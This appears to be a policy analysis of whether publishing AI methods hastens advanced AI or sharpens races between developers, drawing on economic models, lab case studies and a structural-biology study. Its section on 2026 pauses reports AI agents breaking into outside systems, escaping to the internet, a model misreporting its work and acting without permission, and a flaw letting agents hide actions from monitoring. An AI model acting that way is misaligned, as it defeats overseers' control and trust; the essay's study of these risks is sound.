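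Employees also take what they know to their next job. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research showing that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates, and that high turnover moves knowledge quickly between organisations and countries. Trade secret law doesn't stop this, because it doesn't cover an employee's general skill and experience.

Rivals can also work out a method themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead, others identify and reverse-engineer the key advances, and the gap closes until the next jump. If that is right, any estimate of how far rivals lag depends partly on when in the cycle it was made.

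The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a four-month lag behind them suggests, if anything, that followers can catch up without publication. A better test would compare how long rivals take to adopt the leaders' published methods with how long they take to reproduce secret ones. Even this would be imperfect, because companies probably publish the methods they least mind sharing.

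A leader's freedom to be careful depends mostly on its lead over its closest rival, usually another closed developer, so the lag of open models is also the wrong gap to use for much of the race argument. On Epoch AI's index in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but a paper that raised Moonshot's score by a point or two would probably have left OpenAI's lead over Google and Anthropic unchanged.

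### Whether compute decides the lead

Bostrom predicted that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ mainly in compute and data. If he is right, publishing one more method does little to change who is ahead.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models, which gives some support to the idea that compute would matter most if everyone shared their methods. Its share rose from 77 per cent for the best early model to 88 per cent for the best late one, although compute explains only about a third of the differences across all the models they studied. Companies kept some methods private during that period, so the data don't directly test what happens when everyone shares, but they do suggest that compute matters most at the frontier even without full sharing.

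Methods matter much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the same benchmark fell by a factor of 50, and Mertens and colleagues attribute the drop about equally to proprietary and shared techniques. Publication can therefore let many more developers match the frontier models of a year or two earlier, even if it has little effect on the order of the leaders. Whether those developers matter depends on how capable a system must be before it is dangerous.

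The lags allow another rough check. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute should be about ten months behind if G = 15, or eight if G = 30. The lag on private benchmarks is eight to ten months, close to what the difference in compute alone would produce. The lag on public benchmarks is shorter. If G = 15, this means followers get 2.6 to 4 times as much out of their compute as the leaders do on those benchmarks, perhaps through distillation or by training for the tests.

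This comparison is crude because it uses company budgets rather than each model's compute, and it can't show whether companies use the same methods or different ones that are equally good. Still, it fits Epoch AI's conclusion that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier.

### When new developers enter

Publication can also bring in developers who would otherwise have stayed out. The leaders will care about these newcomers only if they learn enough from published work to think they can compete, then find money, chips and staff, and then come close to catching up.

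Bostrom explained why openness helps small groups. If all research is secret, each group has to make every discovery itself, which gives a large group an advantage more than proportional to its size. If research is open and the winner only has to add the last idea, a group's chances rise roughly in proportion to its size. For example, if chances under secrecy rose with the square of size, a laboratory of 1,000 people would be 100 times as likely to win as one of 100, compared with ten times as likely under openness.

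Many developers did enter while the field was fairly open. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Moonshot all formed between 2021 and 2023. They could hardly have started so quickly if Google had kept the transformer secret, but the timing doesn't show that any particular publication led them to enter. Anthropic's early staff came largely from OpenAI and already knew how to build large models. Other founders may have been motivated more by ChatGPT's popularity than by any paper.

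The effect of an extra developer depends on the model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory devotes more of its compute to capability research as the number of laboratories grows, if the total danger at a given research share stays the same. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, the others may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a newcomer well behind the existing follower makes no difference when everyone's capability is public.

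A newcomer can read every published paper but may still be unable to afford the chips needed to train a leading model. Publishing methods therefore probably brings in more developers of cheap models than rivals to OpenAI.

### When investors or governments take notice

A publication can make a race worse without helping any rival technically. An investor or an official reads about it, decides that the technology is more valuable or that a competitor is closer than they thought, and gives a developer money to move faster or pressures it to do so. The developer then takes less care. This can happen even if the method is no good, as long as people believe it is good.

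The clearest early case of rivals reacting began with a product, ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China, and Chinese laboratories rushed to build their own models. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's training code or weights, so most of the pressure came from seeing what it could do. The two shocks came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

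Governments might respond more dangerously than investors because they have fewer ways to restrain one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes stop companies from competing at the expense of safety, but that this is hard to do across national borders. It warns that officials could come to accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. That prediction concerns an extreme race, and few papers about training methods would alarm a government that much.

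Publication can also lead rivals to publish. After DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, several Chinese laboratories did the same, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it opened ERNIE 4.5, according to Epoch AI. An estimate of one release's effects should therefore include any later releases that would not have happened without it.

### When a demonstration is enough

A demonstration can prompt rivals to search for a method even if nobody has published it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first showed it was possible.

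The best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier systems. A small team of academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. They knew some general features of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training innovations, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own paper. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure, compared with 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2, so the academics had matched much of AlphaFold 2's accuracy before DeepMind published its method.

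Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched its scores on several benchmarks 4.3 months later. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

Publishing a method after demonstrating its result therefore helps some rivals more than others. If a leading laboratory could work out the method in two weeks and a weaker one in seven months, publication saves each of them that much time. The leaders stay about as close to each other as before, while the weaker laboratory moves nearer to them. Once a company has demonstrated a result, keeping the method secret does little to avoid provoking its strongest rivals.

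Releasing a product demonstrates a capability to rivals whether or not anyone publishes a paper, so the paper's effect should be measured against the reaction that the release alone would have caused. If the laboratory would never have released the product, the paper is itself the demonstration and accounts for the whole reaction.

### If anyone can copy, the prize is smaller

Economists have a reason to expect publishing to discourage a race. If rivals can copy every discovery immediately, a company earns less from being first and may spend less on trying. Bostrom traces this idea to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Ideas are easy to share, so a firm without some monopoly power can't collect most of the value of the ideas it produces. Monopoly raises the prices of current products, but the profits can fund the development of new ones.

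Lower spending would weaken both objections to publication, because advanced AI would come later and developers would have less to lose by letting a rival go first. But a company with low profits may also have less money for safety, especially for precautions that customers can't see.

The argument applies better to a rule that makes everyone publish than to one laboratory's decision. A single laboratory that publishes leaves its rivals free to keep their own discoveries to themselves, so they still have a prize to compete for. Bostrom thought one laboratory's choice to publish would plausibly speed up progress, especially if the research was theoretical or improved a process. As an exception, he cited a 2003 model by Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist who gives innovations away can drive out so much private research that growth slows.

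Companies would also still have some reasons to do research under a general rule of publishing. Bostrom lists the time rivals take to copy an idea, the skill a company builds by doing its own research, and its need to hire talented people who want to publish. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. His example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and profits from its own deposits even if others copy the method. A developer with huge data centres is in a similar position when a better training method becomes public. Publishing methods could therefore shift competition towards buying chips rather than end it.

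In 2024, the post *Anthropic AI made the right call* made a similar argument about products. It defended the release of Claude 3 on the ground that comparable rivals divide investors' money and reduce one another's power to set prices. Investors might split the sum they would have given OpenAI equally among three companies. This assumes that having more companies to invest in doesn't increase the total. By 2026, according to Epoch AI, American companies were building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks, although several developers had comparable models. Investment might have been even higher with a single dominant company, but fear of competition has clearly not made it small.

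Evidence from other industries on research spillovers is of limited help. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. This suggests that firms benefit from each other's research, but it doesn't show how much less they would spend if copying were free.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* develops the economic case furthest. It builds on models of patent races, in which firms compete to be first to an invention, and covers the period from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on a common pace, they would take 69 months and the chance would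 fall to 4.1 per cent.

In the model, if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, the laboratories would slow to the same pace as under an agreement. None could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. Each discovery would also advance every laboratory's models, so each laboratory would bear the full danger of its own research instead of leaving part of that danger to rivals.

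The result depends on every laboratory publishing everything immediately. In practice, as the paper acknowledges, releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals also read the findings. The paper also leaves out competition for customers and takes its starting figures from a hypothetical scenario. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that openness must cause a race, but a weak defence of any single publication in a mostly secretive industry.

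### Counting each harm once

Earlier arrival of advanced AI and fiercer competition can cause each other. When advanced AI looks close, companies and governments have more reason to compete for it and less time to negotiate limits. Earlier arrival can therefore leave developers racing without an agreement and countries without laws to govern the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would itself make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

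Competition may also bring advanced AI sooner, because developers who compete harder may invest more, move compute from customers to research, or skip steps. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory that raises its research share from 25 to 50 per cent of its compute, while keeping its safety share at 5 per cent, gets through the dangerous period in 18 months instead of 22.1. Competition in this model is therefore harmful because faster development leaves less time to learn about safety, which is also the harm in the timeline argument.

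Such a loop needn't grow without limit. Suppose a method directly brings advanced AI 3 months closer, and each month of acceleration makes developers compete hard enough to bring it another fifth of a month closer. The first response adds 0.6 months, the next 0.12, and so on, for a total of 3.75 months including the original 3. Counting 3.75 months under the timeline argument and another 0.75 for "racing" would count the 0.75 twice. The simplest approach is to count all 3.75 months as lost time and note that competition caused 0.75 of them, since reducing competition would prevent only that part.

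Less careful development is a separate harm from the earlier arrival of dangerous systems, but the two losses can't simply be added. The table uses the same developer as before, whose compute doubles every six months, and adds a case in which both the arrival date and the share of compute used for safety change. The figures are the developer's total safety compute by the time dangerous systems arrive, in arbitrary units.

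| When dangerous systems arrive | 5% goes to safety | 2.5% goes to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Month 18 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

Together, the separate losses of 53 and 50 per cent come to 77 per cent, not 103, because a developer can't lose the same hour of computing twice.

How much of that 77 per cent each argument accounts for depends on which is applied first. If the date changes first, the date accounts for 53 points and the reduced share for 23 (the total differs because of rounding). If the share changes first, the share accounts for 50 points and the date for 27. Averaging the two orders gives 40 points for the date and 37 for the share.

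*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has the same problem when it divides the extra risk from racing between the contest for the prize and the danger that laboratories impose on each other. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and the common pace. The average over both orders is 44 per cent, so removing the contest second closes only about 19 per cent.

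Skipped tests are especially easy to count twice, because a single decision causes both harms. If a developer drops a three-month test and launches three months sooner, there are two separate losses: legislators and outside researchers have three months less to prepare, and the system is less well tested. The missing test counts only as lost care, and adding it to the preparation time lost through the earlier launch would count it twice.

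## How developers have responded to rivals' advances

A published method can cause a race only if some developer sees its lead shrink and then takes less care. Companies announce new models but rarely disclose cuts in testing, so outsiders have little evidence of whether a developer is taking less care. They have only a few episodes from 2024 and 2025 in which one developer caught up with or passed another. In most of these, the rival launched a product but kept its method secret, so they can be compared with cases where the method was published. If developers react in much the same way to both, publication probably isn't what provokes them.

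### Claude 3

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it published benchmark scores but not the method behind the model. In a debate about the release, Riggs expected that it would not make OpenAI ship its next model any sooner. Another commenter guessed that it would bring OpenAI's next generation forward by about three months, and suspected that such effects compound because each new release draws more investment into the whole industry. A third participant thought the release fairly harmless, but only because the published benchmark results had made Claude 3 look further ahead than it was.

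OpenAI launched GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3 came out. It released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o probably came too soon for OpenAI to have started it in response to Claude 3, though the company could have picked the launch date with Anthropic in mind. GPT-5 is the better candidate for the next generation, and it arrived 29 months after GPT-4. If the commenter was right, it would otherwise have taken about 32 months. The dates fit either view, since outsiders don't know what OpenAI had planned before March 2024.

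Riggs also considered whether OpenAI might reassign its alignment researchers and the fifth of its chips that it had promised to the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He didn't think this had happened, because outsiders would have heard about it. OpenAI closed the team two months later, and the closure became public. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that Jan Leike, the head of alignment, left after disagreeing with the company's leaders over safety. He complained that safety had taken a back seat to shiny products.

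Little besides the timing connects the closure with Claude 3, so it is weak evidence for the race argument. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, but pressure from Anthropic is only one of the things that could have shaped them. OpenAI's board had also briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and several senior people left in the following months. The closure also doesn't show whether the team's people and chips moved to capabilities research, which was Riggs's specific worry.

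He also saw rivals copying each other's precautions. He doubted that OpenAI would have written a policy tying its safeguards to its models' capabilities if Anthropic hadn't had one, though he allowed that both companies may have gotten the idea from METR. If he was right, a competitor near the front can also lead others to invest more in safety, and anyone who makes the race argument has to subtract that benefit from the harm of racing.

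### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the closest thing to a test of publication's effects, because the company published both the model's weights and an account of how it had trained the model to reason. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* attributes the commotion to the model's openness and to DeepSeek's use of less advanced Nvidia chips, which kept the cost down.

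On 28 January, Altman was unusually open for a chief executive about a rival changing his company's schedule. He called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and added that "we will pull up some releases", according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

OpenAI may have changed its plans only slightly in response to DeepSeek. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that the launches Altman mentioned meant o3, a model OpenAI had already unveiled. In the same message, Altman said that OpenAI would mostly keep to its research roadmap and that computing power mattered more than ever. He could have been presenting launches that were coming anyway as an answer to DeepSeek, which would reassure investors and require nothing extra of OpenAI.

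OpenAI launched o3-mini soon afterwards. Pastor reports that Altman, taking questions from the public on Reddit, admitted that OpenAI had lost some of its lead and might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. So the leader noticed, which is the third of the four steps from a publication to a race.

It is less clear what Altman was reacting to. In the same week, DeepSeek published R1's method, released its weights, and offered a strong product at a low price. OpenAI can't have learned much from the method, since it had been selling its own reasoning models for four months. It did learn that a company with far fewer chips had nearly caught up and was charging less. DeepSeek could have shown that with a closed model, but releasing the weights also let other companies run R1 and build on it. That brought more competitors close to OpenAI and made it harder to keep prices high.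 Altman remarked on both price and open source, so he may have been reacting to the cheaper rival, the open weights, or both.

In the spring, OpenAI said it would release an open model. It had previously cited the risk that Chinese firms would use its technology as one reason not to release such models. Rao, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2025), did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill if it kept ignoring people who work with open models.

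OpenAI's delay of its open model, the product that competed most directly with DeepSeek's, goes against the race argument. OpenAI had planned to release the model in early summer, postponed it, and in July 2025 postponed it again with no new date. Altman said the company wanted more safety checks because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. Aidan Clark, a vice-president for research, called the model phenomenal and said his team needed more time to perfect it, so some of the delay may have been about quality.

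### The report of shorter testing

On 11 April 2025, less than three months after R1's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and described the testing as less thorough, with fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks testers found.

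TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says the eight were OpenAI staff or outside testers. It attributes the cut in testing to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead, particularly of open-weights models from companies like DeepSeek. If that is correct, a publication led to less safety testing at a leading company, as the race argument predicts.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because all the articles trace back to one newspaper report. The article that blames DeepSeek is a short second-hand summary. When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety rules.

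The accounts of eight people who saw OpenAI's testing from the inside are good evidence that it got shorter, but much weaker evidence about why. The comparison is with an earlier period when testing took months, so the change could have come before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI was also competing with Google and Anthropic, which had published far less about their methods than DeepSeek had.

More frequent launches would also shorten testing, even if nobody decided to be less careful. A team that tests one model a year can spend up to 12 months on it, while a team of the same size that tests six a year has two months for each. A fall from months to days is larger than that, but automated tests could account for some of the rest, since they are faster than testing by hand. Competition may also be the reason for the frequent launches.

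The order of events in July is slight evidence that DeepSeek did not simply make OpenAI stop caring about tests, since the company held back its answer to DeepSeek to run more of them. It seems more likely that OpenAI tests hardest where a mistake would be permanent and saves time on models it can change or withdraw.

### Gemini 3

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which topped the main leaderboards. Google published no method that would have let others reproduce the model, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had declared its own "code red" three years earlier, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business, as Goldman (2025) notes in Fortune.

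Altman told teams to focus on the quality of ChatGPT and delay other products, according to DW, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the memo. Sun (2025) names advertising and AI agents among the delayed projects. Sun also cites a report from The Verge that OpenAI had moved up the launch of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

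The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.2 well before Gemini 3 appeared, but it could still have hurried the launch. If The Verge's sources were right, this moved the launch forward by less than three weeks. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees asked for a later date so that they could improve the model. Those improvements could have been to its safety or to capabilities such as working with spreadsheets.

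The code red took resources from advertising and agents, but none were reported to have come from safety research. Riggs had foreseen something like this in 2024. He thought a company under pressure could draw on its other products first, to avoid the backlash that cutting safety would bring. A large company can give up other work instead of safety, at least for a few weeks. People who make the race argument usually overlook this and treat speed and safety as the only things a developer can trade against each other.

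The episode matters even less for when advanced AI arrives. Launching a finished model three weeks early gets it to customers sooner, but OpenAI already had the capability. Moving staff from advertising to ChatGPT may have sped up later models slightly.

Google kept Gemini 3's methods secret and DeepSeek published R1's, yet Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI more and led to the code red. We would expect the opposite if publishing a method provoked rivals more than keeping it secret. Two cases can't settle this, particularly as ChatGPT's traffic was reportedly falling that December and Google could reach far more consumers than DeepSeek could. But they fit a simple account in which companies respond to losing customers and rankings, regardless of how the rival got ahead. On that account, a paper has little effect on rivals until somebody turns it into a competing product.

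### Rules that depend on rivals

Two companies have stated in writing that their precautions may depend on what others do. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they require. Most of the attention went to other changes in the revision. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) led with the company's decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

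Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a different frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Such a clause has a reasonable justification. If a rival has released a model that helps anyone write dangerous malware, and nobody can recall it, OpenAI protects few people by blocking the same help in its own model. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If one company's AI system has escaped its developer's control, a second escaped system is an additional danger, which the first does not excuse.

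A paper about an optimizer wouldn't trigger the clause, which applies only if a rival's system is dangerous; a small lead isn't enough. Publishing the weights of a very capable model could trigger it, since people who run a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. The clause would then permit another company to take less care because of that publication, whether or not the gap between the two companies had changed.

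In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues assumed in 2013, that the leader chooses as much safety as its lead allows. But their leader gives up safety gradually as the gap closes, while under a rule with a threshold the whole pledge ends at one point. A publication that narrowed Anthropic's lead would not affect the pledge unless the lead fell below "significant", which would release the company from it entirely.

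How often that could happen depends on how often Anthropic has such a lead. On Epoch AI's index in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was behind the best models from OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic had judged its position by that index, it would have had no lead to lose, and another publication by anyone would not have affected the pledge.

These clauses are the best evidence that developers accept part of the race argument. But they only allow a company to go ahead, and it could still choose to hold back.

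### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI already had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.

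Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. OpenAI admitted to significant costs and delays in its frontier research. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems, while many other projects had to wait.

One of the setbacks is lasting and can be estimated. OpenAI now monitors its models' activity more closely, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. If all of OpenAI's work needed 20 per cent more compute, the company would be about three and a half weeks behind where it would otherwise be at G = 15. The real delay is smaller because the monitoring covers only some of its work, but OpenAI still accepted it when rivals were close.

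On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

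At the end of September OpenAI also called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. It was more likely than its predecessor to misreport what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes started work without the user's permission. It was also a better writer and needed less help with long tasks, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), so OpenAI held back a product that was in some ways stronger than the one it was selling.

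Anthropic had slowed down too. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers with close rivals always put speed first. They are stronger evidence than a statement of principle because the companies gave up time and compute to carry them out. But the race argument requires only that a developer take less care than it would with a larger lead, not that it take none. No one can check whether OpenAI would have paused for three months if it had had a year's lead. None of the pauses followed the publication of a method, so they provide evidence about whether competition displaces safety work, but little about whether publication increases competition.

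OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its models had broken into other people's systems, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Customers don't want a model that lies about its work, so holding back GPT-6.1 was partly ordinary quality control. Such precautions are profitable even in a close race, so they are weak evidence about whether developers would take unprofitable ones, which the race argument concerns.

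The pauses also delayed advanced AI only modestly. OpenAI kept developing GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling its launch. It plans to put the underlying model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models on it, InfoCity reports. The two training pauses add up to 25 days, and other research continued during them. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one large run puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which suggests that the pauses' effect on timelines could have been small. The cancelled launch matters for the race argument because it showed care before deployment, but it hardly changed when advanced AI would arrive.

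### What OpenAI changed in October

After the September pause, OpenAI adopted a more expensive way of training its most advanced models. It now trains them without access to the open internet, using a large indexed collection of stored web pages and simulated online environments, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). An OpenAI security engineer had said in September that this was difficult because training draws on many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and alter the training environments.

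Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that cutting AI models off from the internet would be worthwhile. He thought it would practically mean moving research teams into the data centres, and he questioned whether the safety gain could justify the burden for a company that did it alone. This is the race argument applied to one precaution, since a developer that isolates its models bears the whole burden and its rivals don't have to follow.

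Anthropic had taken a similar precaution two weeks before OpenAI's announcement by starting to restrict its newest models' access to the internet, InfoCom reports. The companies may have influenced each other, as Riggs thought they had over safety policies, or both may have reacted to the same run of incidents. Either way, a precaution puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its nearest rival takes it too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm may likewise keep to a safe pace if it expects the other firm to do the same.

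An outside review reflects less well on OpenAI's earlier precautions. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the company's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and described their findings on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Competition could explain the gaps, but so could the difficulty of securing systems against agents that find flaws no person has noticed.

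### A measured case from structural biology

Each of the AI cases happened only once, with nothing to compare it to. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a field where comparison is possible. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores the quality of each structure by standard measures. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses a sample of 20,434 of these structures.

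Scientists who get a result first receive more credit, and they compete hardest over important proteins. Hill and Stein therefore estimated how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They used facts available in advance, such as the kind of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the structure would receive. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

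Teams were about 60 per cent more likely to race over the important proteins, though such races were still uncommon, at roughly one protein in ten. Scientists finished work on the important proteins about two and a half months faster, but its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same senior scientist, quality still dropped by about half a standard deviation, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't explain most of the drop.

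Important proteins might be harder to solve well, but adjusting for the size of the molecules reduced the effect by only a tenth. As a better check, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with mapping as many proteins as possible. Most of their structures never appear in a journal, and they have less reason to care who is first. If important proteins are harder, these groups should have the same difficulty with them.

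The quality of the genomics groups' work fell by about 0.26 standard deviations on important proteins, compared with 0.65 for everyone else in the same analysis. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, roughly 0.4, to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the genomics groups may also care a little about publishing first. The groups also spent almost two months longer on important proteins, while other scientists spent two and a half months less.

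Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with similar proteins from other species, which gives an estimate that doesn't depend on predicted citations. Human proteins attract more competition, probably because they have medical uses, and are if anything slightly simpler. In a separate survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined a project of their own. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that probably nobody was.

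| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the difference in structural genomics groups | 4.3 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human and other proteins | about 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |
| Survey, rival likely and rival unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | fewer checks planned |

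All four comparisons point the same way. The survey varied the threat of competition at random, which rules out most other explanations for its result, but it recorded what scientists said they would do, and only about a tenth of those invited completed it. Together with the archive, which shows what scientists actually did, it is strong evidence that people who fear being beaten spend less time on their work and do it less well.

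This evidence supports the second step of the race argument, that a developer with a rival close behind puts less into safety. The support is indirect because a scientist who skips a check on a protein is only somewhat like a company that skips a test on a model. But no AI company has provided evidence this good about itself.

The study gives less support to someone who objects to publishing. Structural biologists hurry because they want the credit for publishing first, and in Hill and Stein's model they race in secret, unable to see how far their rivals have got. The structural genomics groups deposited their structures over a year sooner on average than other groups, usually without waiting to write a paper. Unlike those groups, they didn't rush the important proteins. Evidently, researchers can share results quickly and still work carefully when they have little to gain from being first.

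*Race to the bottom*, Hill and Stein's summary for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, draws a similar lesson. It suggests that governments fund large collaborations that share results and credit, and describes journals that promise to consider papers from teams that have recently been beaten to a result. Both measures reduce the advantage of being first without requiring anyone to publish less.

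The size of the effect among AI developers would depend partly on how much they stand to gain by being first. Structural biologists gain surprisingly little. An earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. If scientists cut corners for so small a reward, companies with billions at stake might cut more. On the other hand, developers may have more reason to be careful, because rushing can hurt them, as it did OpenAI in July 2026, whereas a scientist who rushes a structure rarely suffers for it.

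The size of the change in competition also matters. In the survey, one group read that the chance of a rival was below 10 per cent, and the other read that it was above 90 per cent. This difference of at least 80 points took six months off a 17-month project. If the effect is proportional, a 10-point change would take off about three weeks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already know they have close rivals, so one published training method would probably change their estimate of the competition by much less than 80 points.

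Rushed work in biology is also mostly repairable. About 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of the resolution that drug designers need, but later teams often solve the same protein again, and Hill and Stein found that they eventually recover most of the lost quality. Repeating a typical structure costs around $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. An AI developer can often repair a rushed model too, by withdrawing it or training it further, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-6.1 Astra. But these remedies could not undo the kind of catastrophe that worries people who make the race argument.

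## Where the two arguments give different advice

People who make the timeline argument expect different consequences from a publication than people who make the race argument, and they would respond differently.

| | Timeline argument | Race argument |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | New levels of capability arrive earlier | Rivals launch earlier than planned, perhaps with models they had already trained |
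| Size of the lead | No particular change | Shrinks |
| Number of developers | No particular change | More of them near the front |
| Testing time for each model | No change | Shorter |
| Share of resources for safety | No change | Smaller |
| What would count against the argument | Dangerous capabilities arrive no sooner, because developers already had the method or soon found it | The lead shrinks, but testing time and the safety share hold up |
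| Remedy | Slower research | A protected lead, or common rules that bind every developer |

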